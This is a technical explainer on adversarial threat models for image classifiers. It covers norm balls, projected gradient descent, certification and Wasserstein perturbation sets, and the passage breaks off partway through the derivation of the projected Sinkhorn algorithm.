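# Adversarial threat models beyond norm balls: Wasserstein distance and learned perturbation sets

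## Perturbation sets and the norm ball

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard example, which also appears in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a copy that people cannot tell apart from the original. Researchers in adversarial robustness try to build models that do not fail this way. Any claim that a model is robust refers to a set of allowed changes, because a model that withstands faint noise may still fail when the picture is tilted. For years that set was almost always a norm ball, which limits how much the pixel values may change. Between 2019 and 2021 Eric Wong, Zico Kolter and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed two replacements. One limits how much brightness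 moves across the image and how far, and the other comes from a generative model trained on examples of real changes.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported adversarial examples for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the small change to an image that would most increase a network's error, and found changes that people could hardly see. The same altered image often fooled a second network trained on different data, so the errors were not specific to one training run.

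Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave linearly enough for tiny changes to many inputs to add up to a large change in the output. In a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, raising each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative increases the output by ε·m·n. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has about 150,000 inputs, so the output can change a lot even when each input's change is invisible.

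### The attack as a search

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to state one for every defence they propose, because otherwise no experiment could refute the defence. Most papers on image classifiers assume by convention that any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, and that the attacker knows the model completely, including its weights. That leaves what the attacker may do, and much of the literature uses "threat model" to mean only the set of allowed changes.

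Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, call this the perturbation set S(x): the inputs that count as equivalent to x, all of which should therefore receive the same label as x. An attack on a classifier h at an image x with correct label y is then an optimisation problem:

maximise loss(h(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x)

The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. If the x′ with the highest loss still gets the right label, the attack has failed.

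Random sampling from S(x) is a poor substitute for this search. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. They also insist that attackers keep to the stated set. An attack that uses another kind of change may show that a claim of robustness is of little use, but it does not disprove the claim. The usefulness of such a claim therefore depends heavily on how researchers choose S(x).

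### Norm balls

The usual choice is an l_p norm ball, S(x) = {x + δ : ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε}. Here δ lists the change to each pixel, the norm ‖δ‖_p condenses the list into one number, and ε is the radius. Four values of p are common:

- p = 0 counts the pixels that change, however much each one changes. (Strictly speaking this is not a norm.)
- p = 1 adds up the absolute changes.
- p = 2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
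- p = infinity takes the largest change to any single pixel.

Consider a row of four pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with values (1, 0, 0, 0).

| Altered row | What happened | l_0 | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4, 0, 0) | one pixel brightened | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | every pixel slightly greyer | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | white pixel moved one place right | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

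Brightening one pixel and greying all four have the same l_1 size. An l_infinity ball of radius 0.1 contains the greyed row but not the brightened one, while an l_0 ball of radius 1 does the reverse. The move to the right is the largest change in the table by every measure except l_0.

The l_infinity ball began with an argument by Goodfellow and colleagues about the precision of digital images. Many images store each value in 8 bits and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, and a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes below that precision. In their best-known demonstration, they changed the output of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, by altering each input value by about the value of the smallest bit in an 8-bit encoding.

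The radii in use now are coarser than that, and they depend on the data set. MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side, and a common l_infinity radius for it is 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. People can still read the digit after a change of that size, because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank paper. CIFAR-10 holds colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the reference leaderboard for the field, fixed the l_infinity radius at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the l_2 radius for CIFAR-10 at 0.5. An l_2 radius of 1.0 allows one value to change by all 255 levels, or a thousand values by 8 levels each.

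Researchers pick these radii so that the correct label should never change inside the ball, but sometimes it does. A small human study in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that roughly 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search a ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the workhorse of the field. It runs as follows:

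1. Start at x, or at a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction of change that raises the loss fastest.
3. Take a small step that way. For the l_infinity ball, every pixel moves by the same fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If the result lies outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
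5. Repeat from step 2.

A single step of the full size ε, with no repetition, is the older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

The projection step depends on the shape of the set. For an l_infinity ball, the nearest point has a closed form (a formula that gives it directly), which clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. For an l_2 ball, if the change from x is longer than ε, the projection multiplies the change by ε divided by its length. Suppose a step takes the row (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0.85, 0.15, 0.05, 0) and the radius is 0.1. Clipping gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.05, 0). For the l_2 ball, the change has length 0.218, so multiplying it by 0.1/0.218 gives about (0.93, 0.07, 0.02, 0). Either projection takes one pass over the pixels.

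Fast projection matters because the attack repeats it at every step. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps per image on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, so a single pass through the training data takes 2.4 million projections. If each one required solving a separate optimisation problem, as it does for the Wasserstein ball, the method would be impractically slow without some shortcut. PGD also works reliably on l_2 and l_infinity balls. When Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, and they took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Gradient attacks fail more easily in the l_0 and l_1 cases, according to Wong (2020), in the Carnegie Mellon doctoral thesis *Provable, structured, and efficient methods for robustness of deep networks*. A precise definition, a fast projection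 and a dependable attack largely explain why l_2 and l_infinity balls became the standard test.

RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, which runs two self-tuning versions of PGD and two other attacks in sequence, one of which needs no gradients. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench tracks. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images and 75.28% under attack.

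### Training against attacks

Adversarial training defends against these attacks by attacking the model while it learns. For each training image, it runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked image instead of the original. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a min-max problem, in which the inner maximisation finds the image in S(x) with the highest loss and the outer minimisation finds weights that make that loss as low as possible. Under the single-step attack, the accuracy of their MNIST network fell from 99.2% to 6.4% with ordinary training. An adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest PGD attack they tried at radius 0.3. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10, at 45.8% under attack and 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% on clean images for a network with ordinary training. The same method can be used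 with sets other than norm balls, provided there is a quick way to search them.

PGD may miss the worst image in the set, so a low loss on the attacked images doesn't guarantee a low loss on the others. Wong recounts how researchers released heuristic defences so fast, and tested them so optimistically, that others began to publish papers breaking several at a time. Among these heuristic defences, PGD training has notably held up.

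### Proofs instead of attacks

Certified robustness replaces the search for adversarial examples with a proof that the prediction stays the same everywhere in S(x), which covers even attacks not yet invented, as long as they stay within the set. Exact proofs do not scale to large networks, so most methods compute conservative bounds. One family of methods starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel can take and bounds the value of each unit, layer by layer, up to the output. If the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, the set contains no adversarial example. Because these bounds are loose, the method may fail to certify an image even when no adversarial example exists in the set.

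Randomized smoothing gets around the network's internals altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image many times over, classify every noisy copy and output the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under the noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer cannot change within the l_2 radius

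R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. In practice one can only estimate the two probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty. The method made certification feasible on full-size ImageNet photographs, with 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. Cohen and colleagues also proved that, from these probabilities alone, Gaussian noise can certify an l_2 ball of radius R and nothing larger. The shape of the noise fixes the shape of the guarantee, so other perturbation sets need other constructions.

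Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. Suppose an attack leaves 600 of 1,000 test images correctly classified, and a certificate covers 350. True robust accuracy is then between 35% and 60%, because 250 images have been neither broken nor proved safe. Computing the exact figure is NP-hard for norm balls even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note, so this gap rarely closes. A better attack lowers the upper bound without any change to the model.

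### The shift that norm balls misjudge

All of this takes S(x) as given, but the norm ball is the wrong choice of S(x) for some ordinary changes. A handwritten "1" in the style of MNIST might be a crisp white stroke, two pixels wide and twenty tall, on a black background. If it shifts one pixel to the right, a person reads the same digit, but twenty pixels have gone from white to black and twenty from black to white. The change measures 40 in l_0 and l_1, about 6.3 in l_2, and 1 in l_infinity. Erasing the stroke instead turns forty pixels from white to black, and all four measurements are the same. Any l_p ball around the original that contains the shifted digit therefore also contains the blank image.

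Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, open with a similar picture of six pixels. Shifting the image by one place is as large as a change can be in l_infinity, while greying every pixel is a small change. Under Wasserstein distance, which measures how much pixel mass must move and how far to turn one image into the other, the shift is the smaller change. They propose keeping the attack and the training procedure but replacing the norm ball with a Wasserstein ball.

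Nobody can write down the set for changes such as weather or lighting, so in the 2020 paper, which appeared at ICLR in 2021, Wong, by then at MIT, and Kolter proposed learning it from pairs of images in which one is an altered version of the other. Two of their data sets supply such pairs. One is CIFAR-10-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of artificial damage, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. They designed the data set to measure average accuracy under ordinary damage, with no attacker choosing the worst case.

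The Multi-Illumination data, from *A Dataset of Multi-Illumination Images in the Wild* (Murmann, Gharbi and colleagues, 2019), are real photographs of 1,016 scenes in 95 rooms of homes and offices. A motorised flash lit each scene from 25 directions, and crowd workers marked which parts were wood, metal, fabric and so on. Turning the flash moves shadows and highlights across the whole picture but doesn't change the materials.

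## The Wasserstein ball: what it allows and what it excludes

We can picture a greyscale image as sand spread over a grid, with more sand where the image is brighter. The Wasserstein distance between two images is the least work needed to rearrange the first into the second, where work is the amount of sand moved times how far it travels.

Computer vision researchers used this idea long before anyone studied adversarial examples. In 1989 Peleg, Werman and Rom gave each pixel as many pebbles as its grey level, scaled two images to the same number of pebbles, and looked for the matching with the smallest total distance between paired pebbles. *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval* (Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas, 2000) adapted the method to searching image collections by colour and texture, and called it the earth mover's distance. The same mathematics can compare documents,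 or cells by their gene expression.

### The definition

Wong and colleagues start by dividing every pixel by the image's total, so that the values sum to 1. Let x and y be two such images with n pixels each. The definition needs two tables:

- The cost matrix C gives the price C_ij of moving one unit of mass from pixel i to pixel j. Wong and colleagues use the straight-line distance between the two positions, so a move to the next pixel costs 1, a diagonal move costs 1.41, and staying put is free.
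- The transport plan Π gives the amount Π_ij that moves from pixel i to pixel j. No entry is negative. Row i must sum to x_i, because all the mass at pixel i has to end up somewhere, and column j must sum to y_j, the mass that pixel j should have at the end.

The distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

d_W(x, y) = min over Π of Σ_ij Π_ij C_ij

The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around x contains every image within distance ε of x. (With this cost matrix, the distance is the 1-Wasserstein distance. Higher orders raise the pixel distance to a power and so make long moves dearer.)

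Since the total mass is 1, the distance is the average number of pixels the mass travels. A radius of 0.1 lets an attacker move 10% of the mass by one pixel, 5% by two pixels, or 1% by ten. The handwritten "1" from the previous section is a white stroke of forty pixels on black, so each white pixel holds 2.5% of the mass. At radius 0.1, the attacker can move four white pixels one pixel sideways, which roughens the edge of the stroke and leaves the rest unchanged.

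In colour images, Wong and colleagues let mass move only within the red, green or blue channel, so it can't move from red to blue however large the budget. For speed, they also restrict each move to a 5 by 5 window, at most two pixels horizontally and two vertically. The images reachable this way are a subset of the full ball, so an attack that succeeds under the restriction is still a valid Wasserstein attack.

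Levine and Feizi (2019) prove in *Wasserstein Smoothing* that the l_1 change between two normalised images is at most twice their Wasserstein distance. This is because any mass that moves travels at least one pixel and changes at most two pixel values, one where it leaves and one where it arrives. For such images, a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 therefore lies inside an l_1 ball of radius 0.2. The Wasserstein ball excludes the images in that l_1 ball in which mass has travelled far.

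### Ten pixels

In a row of ten pixels, the first five hold 0.2 each and the other five hold 0. One change shifts the picture one pixel to the right. Another spreads the mass evenly, so that every pixel holds 0.1.

| Change | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift one pixel right | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Grey to a uniform 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

The attacker can produce the shift by moving all the mass one pixel, at a transport cost of 1 × 1 = 1.0. Moving the 0.2 in the first pixel to the sixth and leaving the rest in place also costs 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. Either way, two pixels change completely, the first from full to empty and the sixth from empty to full.

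The greying changes each pixel by only half the range, but half the mass has to cross into the empty half. Moving 0.1 from each of the first five pixels five places to the right gives a mass times distance of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. This can be checked with a formula for the one-dimensional case, used by Levine and Feizi, that adds up the absolute differences between the running totals of the two rows. Here the differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which sum to 2.5.

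So l_infinity and Wasserstein distance rank the two changes in opposite order, as they did for the six-pixel picture. But in this row l_1 and l_2 rank them in the same order as Wasserstein distance, so the example is an argument against l_infinity more than against norms in general.

The handwritten "1" is a better example because none of the four norms distinguished a one-pixel shift from erasing the stroke. The shifted image is at Wasserstein distance 1 from the original. Spreading the ink evenly over the frame gives a distance of at least 6.5 if the stroke is in the middle, because the columns of pixels are on average that far from it. The blank image has no mass, so no transport plan leads to it.

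However, shifting a pattern can produce a larger Wasserstein distance than erasing it. Suppose the ten pixels hold alternating stripes of 0.2 and 0. Shifting the stripes by one pixel still gives a distance of 1, but greying them to a uniform 0.1 now gives only 0.5, because half the mass of each bright pixel moves to the dark pixel beside it. A ball of radius 0.5 around this image therefore contains the uniform grey image but not the shifted stripes. Wasserstein distance is small when mass moves only locally, as it does when blurring removes fine texture.

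The ball is also convex, so it contains every blend of any two images in it. Blending their transport plans in the same proportions gives a valid plan whose transport cost is at most the larger of the two original costs. For example, a ball of radius 1 around a digit contains the digit shifted one pixel left or right, so it also contains the half-and-half mixture of the two, which is a double exposure. Convexity makes projection onto the ball tractable, but it also means that no Wasserstein ball can consist of translations alone.

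### Even a one-pixel shift is outside the usual radii

Wong and colleagues present the Wasserstein distance as naturally covering scaling, rotation, translation and distortion. Wu, Wang and Yu likewise write in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) that a slight translation or rotation usually changes the distance little. But whether a change is small enough to fall within the ball depends on the radius, and for translations the exact distance is easy to calculate.

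If nothing leaves the frame, shifting an image by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of exactly 1, whatever the image shows. Moving all the mass by one pixel achieves this distance, and no other plan gives a smaller one. This is because the image's centre of mass moves by one pixel, and its displacement is the average of all the individual displacements, so their average length must be at least one pixel. This lower bound is a standard result, which *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) covers for the distance of order 2. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (2022) includes a short proof for all orders and shows that a pure translation meets the bound exactly.

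Wong and colleagues report their main CIFAR-10 result at radius 0.1, and Wu and colleagues test radii from 0.001 to 0.005. All of these balls exclude a one-pixel shift, whose Wasserstein distance is ten times the first radius and at least two hundred times the others. A ball of radius 0.1 allows a shift of a tenth of a pixel, which amounts to mixing 10% of the image shifted by one pixel into the original.

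The radii are this small because that is enough to fool a network. At radius 0.01, Wong and colleagues made an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier fail on a quarter of the test images. A translation spreads the allowed change evenly over the whole image, but an attacker can concentrate it on the few pixels that matter most to the classifier.

Photographs complicate the calculation, because they fill the frame. When one shifts, some content leaves at one edge and something else has to fill the gap at the other, so the cost may not be exactly 1. Measurements help here. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, applied fixed translations, rotations and blurs to every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and averaged the distances:

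| Change | MNIST, l_2 | MNIST, Wasserstein | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation by 5% of the width | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Translation by 10% | 8.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Translation by 20% | 10.3 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Rotation by 5° | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Rotation by 10° | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Rotation by 20° | 7.8 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Gaussian blur, 3 pixels wide | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Gaussian blur, 5 pixels wide | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
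| Gaussian blur, 7 pixels wide | 6.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The distances above must be in pixels. Hu and colleagues multiply each radius in their attack results by the number of pixels in the image, but the distances above can't be on that scale, since a one-pixel shift of an MNIST digit would then come to 784. The rotations are consistent with pixels, because turning a digit by 5° moves ink that lies six pixels from the centre by about half a pixel. The translations fit less well. Five per cent of an MNIST image's width is 1.4 pixels, but the measured distance is 1.0, perhaps because of rounding to whole pixels.

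The distance between colour images also depends on how the channels are normalised. Hu and colleagues normalise each channel separately and add the three distances, so by their formula a one-pixel shift has a distance of 3. Levine and Feizi normalise the three channels together, which gives the same shift a distance of 1. If the CIFAR-10 column uses the sum, its entries must be divided by three before they are compared with radii on the other scale. Even then, the smallest entry is about 0.27, well over twice the 0.1 of Wong and colleagues and more than fifty times the largest radius of Wu and colleagues.

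On MNIST, by contrast, Wong and colleagues let their attack grow to radius 2, and Wu and colleagues test radii up to 0.5. A slight blur fits within radius 0.5 on average, a 5° rotation roughly fits within it, and a one-pixel shift fits within radius 1. The stated motivation therefore holds up reasonably well for handwritten digits but fails for small photographs.

Wasserstein distance does reflect the size of a translation better than l_2 distance. When the translation of an MNIST digit grows from 5% to 20% of the width, the Wasserstein distance roughly quadruples, while the l_2 distance only doubles. Once a shifted stroke no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further hardly changes the l_2 distance, but the Wasserstein distance keeps growing with the shift. The usual CIFAR-10 radii nevertheless exclude translations.

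Increasing the radius to 1 on CIFAR-10 would admit whole-image shifts, but it would also let the attacker move every bit of mass by one pixel in whatever direction does the most damage. Hu and colleagues suggest keeping the radius and adding a smoothness condition, since translations, rotations and blurs all move neighbouring pixels in a coordinated way. One version bounds the variance of the displacements in the transport plan. This variance is zero for a pure translation, which moves everything by the same amount, and high for a scattered attack. The condition isn't convex, so it doesn't fit into the existing projection methods, and Hu and colleagues left the problem open.

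### Brightness and the pixel range

The Wasserstein ball allows an attacker to dim an image, because images are normalised before they are compared. Dividing every pixel by 30 makes a picture almost black, but its Wasserstein distance from the original is still zero. Hu and colleagues dimmed the MNIST test set this way, and the network that Wong and colleagues had trained to withstand Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the digits.

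Dividing by 30 takes white from level 255 to about level 8. The definition counts this as no change, so a model that is robust at any radius, even zero, would have to classify the dimmed image correctly. One could reasonably argue that failing on such a drastically dimmed image is acceptable, but Hu and colleagues also show a digit that the network gets wrong after dimming by a factor of only three.

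Rubner and colleagues pointed out in 2000 that the earth mover's distance is a true metric only between distributions with the same total mass. In practice, Wong and colleagues' attack met this condition by multiplying its output by the original image's total, which kept the brightness the same. The gap in the definition therefore doesn't affect their published attack results, but it matters to anyone who tries to attack or certify everything the definition literally includes.

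The repair by Hu and colleagues is a constrained Wasserstein ball. An altered image x′ belongs to it if it meets three conditions:

1. The Wasserstein distance between x and x′, after normalisation, is at most ε.
2. The pixel values of x′ have the same total as those of x.
3. Every pixel of x′ lies between 0 and 1.

Wu and colleagues define nearly the same set without normalising the images. They define the distance only between images of equal mass and set the budget at ε times the image's total mass, so a radius of 0.1 still means moving 10% of the mass by one pixel.

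The second condition rules out any change in overall brightness, at any radius, whereas before the repair such changes added nothing to the distance. A photograph of the same scene taken slightly later in the evening, in dimmer light, now falls outside every Wasserstein ball around the first one. For colour images, Hu and colleagues' wording may also leave a smaller gap. They normalise each channel separately but require equal mass only for the image as a whole, so, read literally, the condition lets an attacker dim the red channel and brighten the blue one by the same amount without increasing the distance. Levine and Feizi's version has no such gap, because each channel must keep its own total.

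The third condition is more than a formality. Norm-ball attacks enforce the pixel range by clipping values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. This is harmless because the original image is already within the range, so clipping never moves a pixel further from its original value and the l_p distance cannot grow.

Clipping pixel values after a Wasserstein attack removes mass, which can increase the distance from the original image. Take a row of ten pixels with values 0.4 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0.8 in the tenth, for a total of 2.0. The attack moves the 0.4 from the first pixel to the second, which is 20% of the mass moved by one pixel, so the distance is 0.2. The second pixel now holds 1.2, and clipping it to 1 reduces the total to 1.8. After normalisation, the tenth pixel's share rises from 40% to 44.4%, although its value is unchanged. A transport plan now also has to move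 4.4% of the mass eight pixels, from the second to the tenth, which raises the distance from 0.2 to about 0.56.

Under the definition of Wu and colleagues, the distance between the clipped image and the original is undefined, because their pixel values have different totals. Hu and colleagues found that the original attack by Wong and colleagues often used less than half of its budget, so clipping rarely took it over the limit. With a stronger attack that reaches the edge of the ball, clipped images exceeded the budget by 50% on average and in some cases by more than 200%. Hu and colleagues therefore changed the projection step to enforce the pixel range directly, which makes clipping unnecessary.

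Restricting pixels to their valid range protects a model most when many pixels are already at their maximum value, as in MNIST. Wu and colleagues attacked a standard MNIST network at radius 0.1 and reduced its accuracy to 42.6% when they let pixel values leave the valid range. Accuracy was 63.4% when they corrected the attacked images to satisfy the range, so some of the original drop came from invalid images.

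### Moving pixels or moving the data distribution

"Wasserstein robustness" also has an older, quite different meaning. In Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation, the mass is probability instead of brightness. Each point in the space is a whole labelled example, and the ball contains data distributions close to the original one.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, brought this approach to neural networks. They set a cost c(z, z₀) for changing example z₀ into z, typically the squared norm of the difference, with an infinite cost for changing the label. The adversary may choose any distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the training distribution. For a network this problem is intractable at arbitrary ρ, so they replace the fixed budget with a price γ. For each training example z₀, the adversary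 then solves

maximise loss(z) − γ · c(z, z₀) over all z

If the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, this function is concave and has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. Sinha and colleagues use this to certify the average loss under the worst distribution in the ball, though the certificate doesn't guarantee anything about any single image.

A limit on the average change lets an attacker change some images more than others. Suppose that four images lie at distances 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 2.0 from their nearest misclassified inputs. An attacker who may change each image by at most 0.2 can get two of them misclassified. An attacker who may change them by 0.2 on average can make a total change of 0.8, which is enough to get the first three misclassified while leaving the fourth unchanged.

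Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, explain how the order of the Wasserstein distance determines whether the limit on changes applies to each example or to an average. At infinite order, every example has the same fixed limit, as in standard adversarial robustness. At any finite order p, the limit applies to the average of the p-th powers of the changes, so some examples can change far more than others. They also prove that, at every order, a classifier with no robust errors can have a higher worst-case cross-entropy, the usual training loss, than one that errs almost everywhere. This result therefore also applies to ordinary adversarial training.

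In *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) show that the worst-case risk for linear regression over a Wasserstein ball of order p and radius δ equals that of an adversary who gives each of the n samples its own budget t_i, subject to the shared limit ‖t‖_p ≤ n^(1/p) · δ. When p is infinite, every t_i can be as large as δ, and the problem becomes ordinary adversarial training. When p = 2, it becomes the square-root Lasso, an established method for fitting regressions that use few variables.

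At infinite order, distributional robustness limits how much each image can change, measured by the cost the researcher sets between examples. In these three papers that cost comes from a norm, so even this version gives a norm ball rather than the set that Wong and colleagues proposed. One could instead use the pixel-level Wasserstein distance as the cost, but that distance is piecewise linear in the pixel values, and the fast method of Sinha and colleagues needs a strongly convex cost.

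## Finding attacks in a Wasserstein ball: projected Sinkhorn

To attack inside a Wasserstein ball, PGD only needs a new projection step, which finds the nearest image in the ball after each gradient step. Projecting onto the usual norm balls takes a single pass over the pixels. With a Wasserstein ball, even checking whether an image lies inside requires finding the optimal transport plan from the original image, so the projection has to search over images and plans together.

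Let x be the original image, w the image after the gradient step, and z the projected image. The exact projection solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w − z‖² over z and Π, subject to

- row i of Π sums to x_i
- column j of Π sums to z_j
- Σ_ij Π_ij C_ij ≤ ε, so the plan stays within the budget

This is a quadratic program, meaning the objective is a sum of squares and the constraints are linear. Standard software can solve such programs, but this one is very large because the plan has an entry for every pair of pixels. There are 614,656 unknowns for an MNIST digit and more than a million for one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture. The attack must solve a program this large at every step, and Wong and colleagues allow up to 200 steps per digit and 400 per CIFAR-10 picture. They judged an off-the-shelf solver far too slow, so they changed the problem slightly to make it easier to solve.

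### Sinkhorn iteration for ordinary transport

Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, had already made a similar change to compute the transport distance itself. The cost of exact solvers grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of pixels, and comparing two histograms with a few hundred entries could take several seconds. Instead of the transport cost alone, Cuturi minimises

Σ_ij Π_ij C_ij + (1/λ) Σ_ij Π_ij log Π_ij

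The second sum is the plan's negative entropy. It is lower when the plan spreads mass over many routes, so the new term favours such plans. A large λ gives this term little weight and keeps the solution close to the lowest-cost plan.

With this term, the best plan always has the form

Π_ij = u_i · exp(−λC_ij) · v_j

The middle factor depends only on the costs, which leaves 2n unknown numbers instead of n². The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, from 1967, finds them by multiplying each row by whatever number gives it the right sum, then doing the same for each column. Correcting the columns makes the row sums wrong again, but the errors shrink, and the algorithm alternates until both sets of sums are right.

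In a two-pixel example, the cost C_ij is 1 for moving a unit of mass between pixels and 0 for leaving it in place. The first image is (0.75, 0.25) and the second is (0.5, 0.5). With λ = 2.3, exp(−λC_ij) is about 0.1 for moving mass and 1 for leaving it in place.

| Stage | Stays at 1 | Moves 1 to 2 | Moves 2 to 1 | Stays at 2 | Row sums | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.1, 1.1 |
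| Rows rescaled | 0.682 | 0.068 | 0.023 | 0.227 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.705, 0.295 |
| Columns rescaled | 0.484 | 0.115 | 0.016 | 0.385 | 0.599, 0.401 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| After many rounds | 0.495 | 0.255 | 0.005 | 0.245 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The lowest-cost plan moves 0.25 to the right and nothing to the left, for a transport cost of 0.25. The plan in the last row has a cost of 0.26 because the entropy term makes it move 0.005 to the left and an extra 0.005 to the right to compensate.

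For large histograms, Cuturi found the method more than 100,000 times faster than exact solvers on the same processor, and roughly ten times faster still on a graphics card. But on pairs of MNIST digits, the approximate distance stayed about 10% too high even when λ was large. Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet (2017) later proved, in *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration*, that the method approximates the exact distance in time nearly proportional to n², the number of entries in the cost matrix.

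### From distance to projection

Wong and colleagues add the same entropy term to the projection problem:

minimise ½‖w − z‖² + (1/λ) Σ_ij Π_ij log Π_ij, with the same three constraints

To solve it, they multiply the objective by λ, which leaves the solution unchanged, and use Lagrange multipliers. Each constraint gets a multiplier, which works as a price for violating it: α_i for row i, β_j for column j, and ψ ≥ 0 for the budget. The Lagrangian combines the objective and the priced constraints:

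L = (λ/2)‖w − z‖² + Σ_ij Π_ij log Π_ij + ψ(Σ_ij Π_ij C_ij − ε) + Σ_i α_i(x_i − Σ_j Π_ij) + Σ_j β_j(z_j − Σ_i Π_ij)

At the solution, the derivatives with respect to the plan and the image are zero. For the plan this means log Π_ij + 1 + ψC_ij − α_i − β_j = 0, and for the image λ(z_j − w_j) + β_j = 0. Rearranging gives

Π_ij = exp(α_i) · exp(−ψC_ij − 1) · exp(β_j)

z_j = w_j − β_j/λ

The plan has the same form as Cuturi's, with exp(α_i) and exp(β_j) as the row and column factors, but ψ replaces λ in the middle factor. In ordinary Sinkhorn iteration the user fixes λ, which sets how strongly the problem penalizes distance, but here the algorithm has to find the value of ψ at which the plan just meets the budget.

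Substituting both expressions into L removes Π and z and leaves the dual problem, which is to maximise

g(α, β, ψ) = −‖β‖²/(2λ) − ψε + Σ_i α_i x_i + Σ_j β_j w_j − Σ_ij exp(α_i) exp(−ψC_ij − 1) exp(β_j)

For an MNIST digit, this problem has 1,569 unknowns instead of more than 600,000, and the only constraint is ψ ≥ 0. Because g is concave, one can maximize it by improving one group of variables at a time while holding the others fixed. Wong and colleagues call the resulting algorithm projected Sinkhorn. It starts with every α_i and β_j at log(1/n) and ψ at 1, then cycles through three updates.

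**Rows.** Setting the derivative with respect to α_i to zero gives

α_i = log x_i − log Σ_j exp(−ψC_ij − 1) exp(β_j)

This is Cuturi's row step in logarithms, and it rescales row i of the plan to sum to x_i. (An equation in the main text of the 2019 paper omits log x_i, but the pseudocode there and Wong's thesis both include it.)

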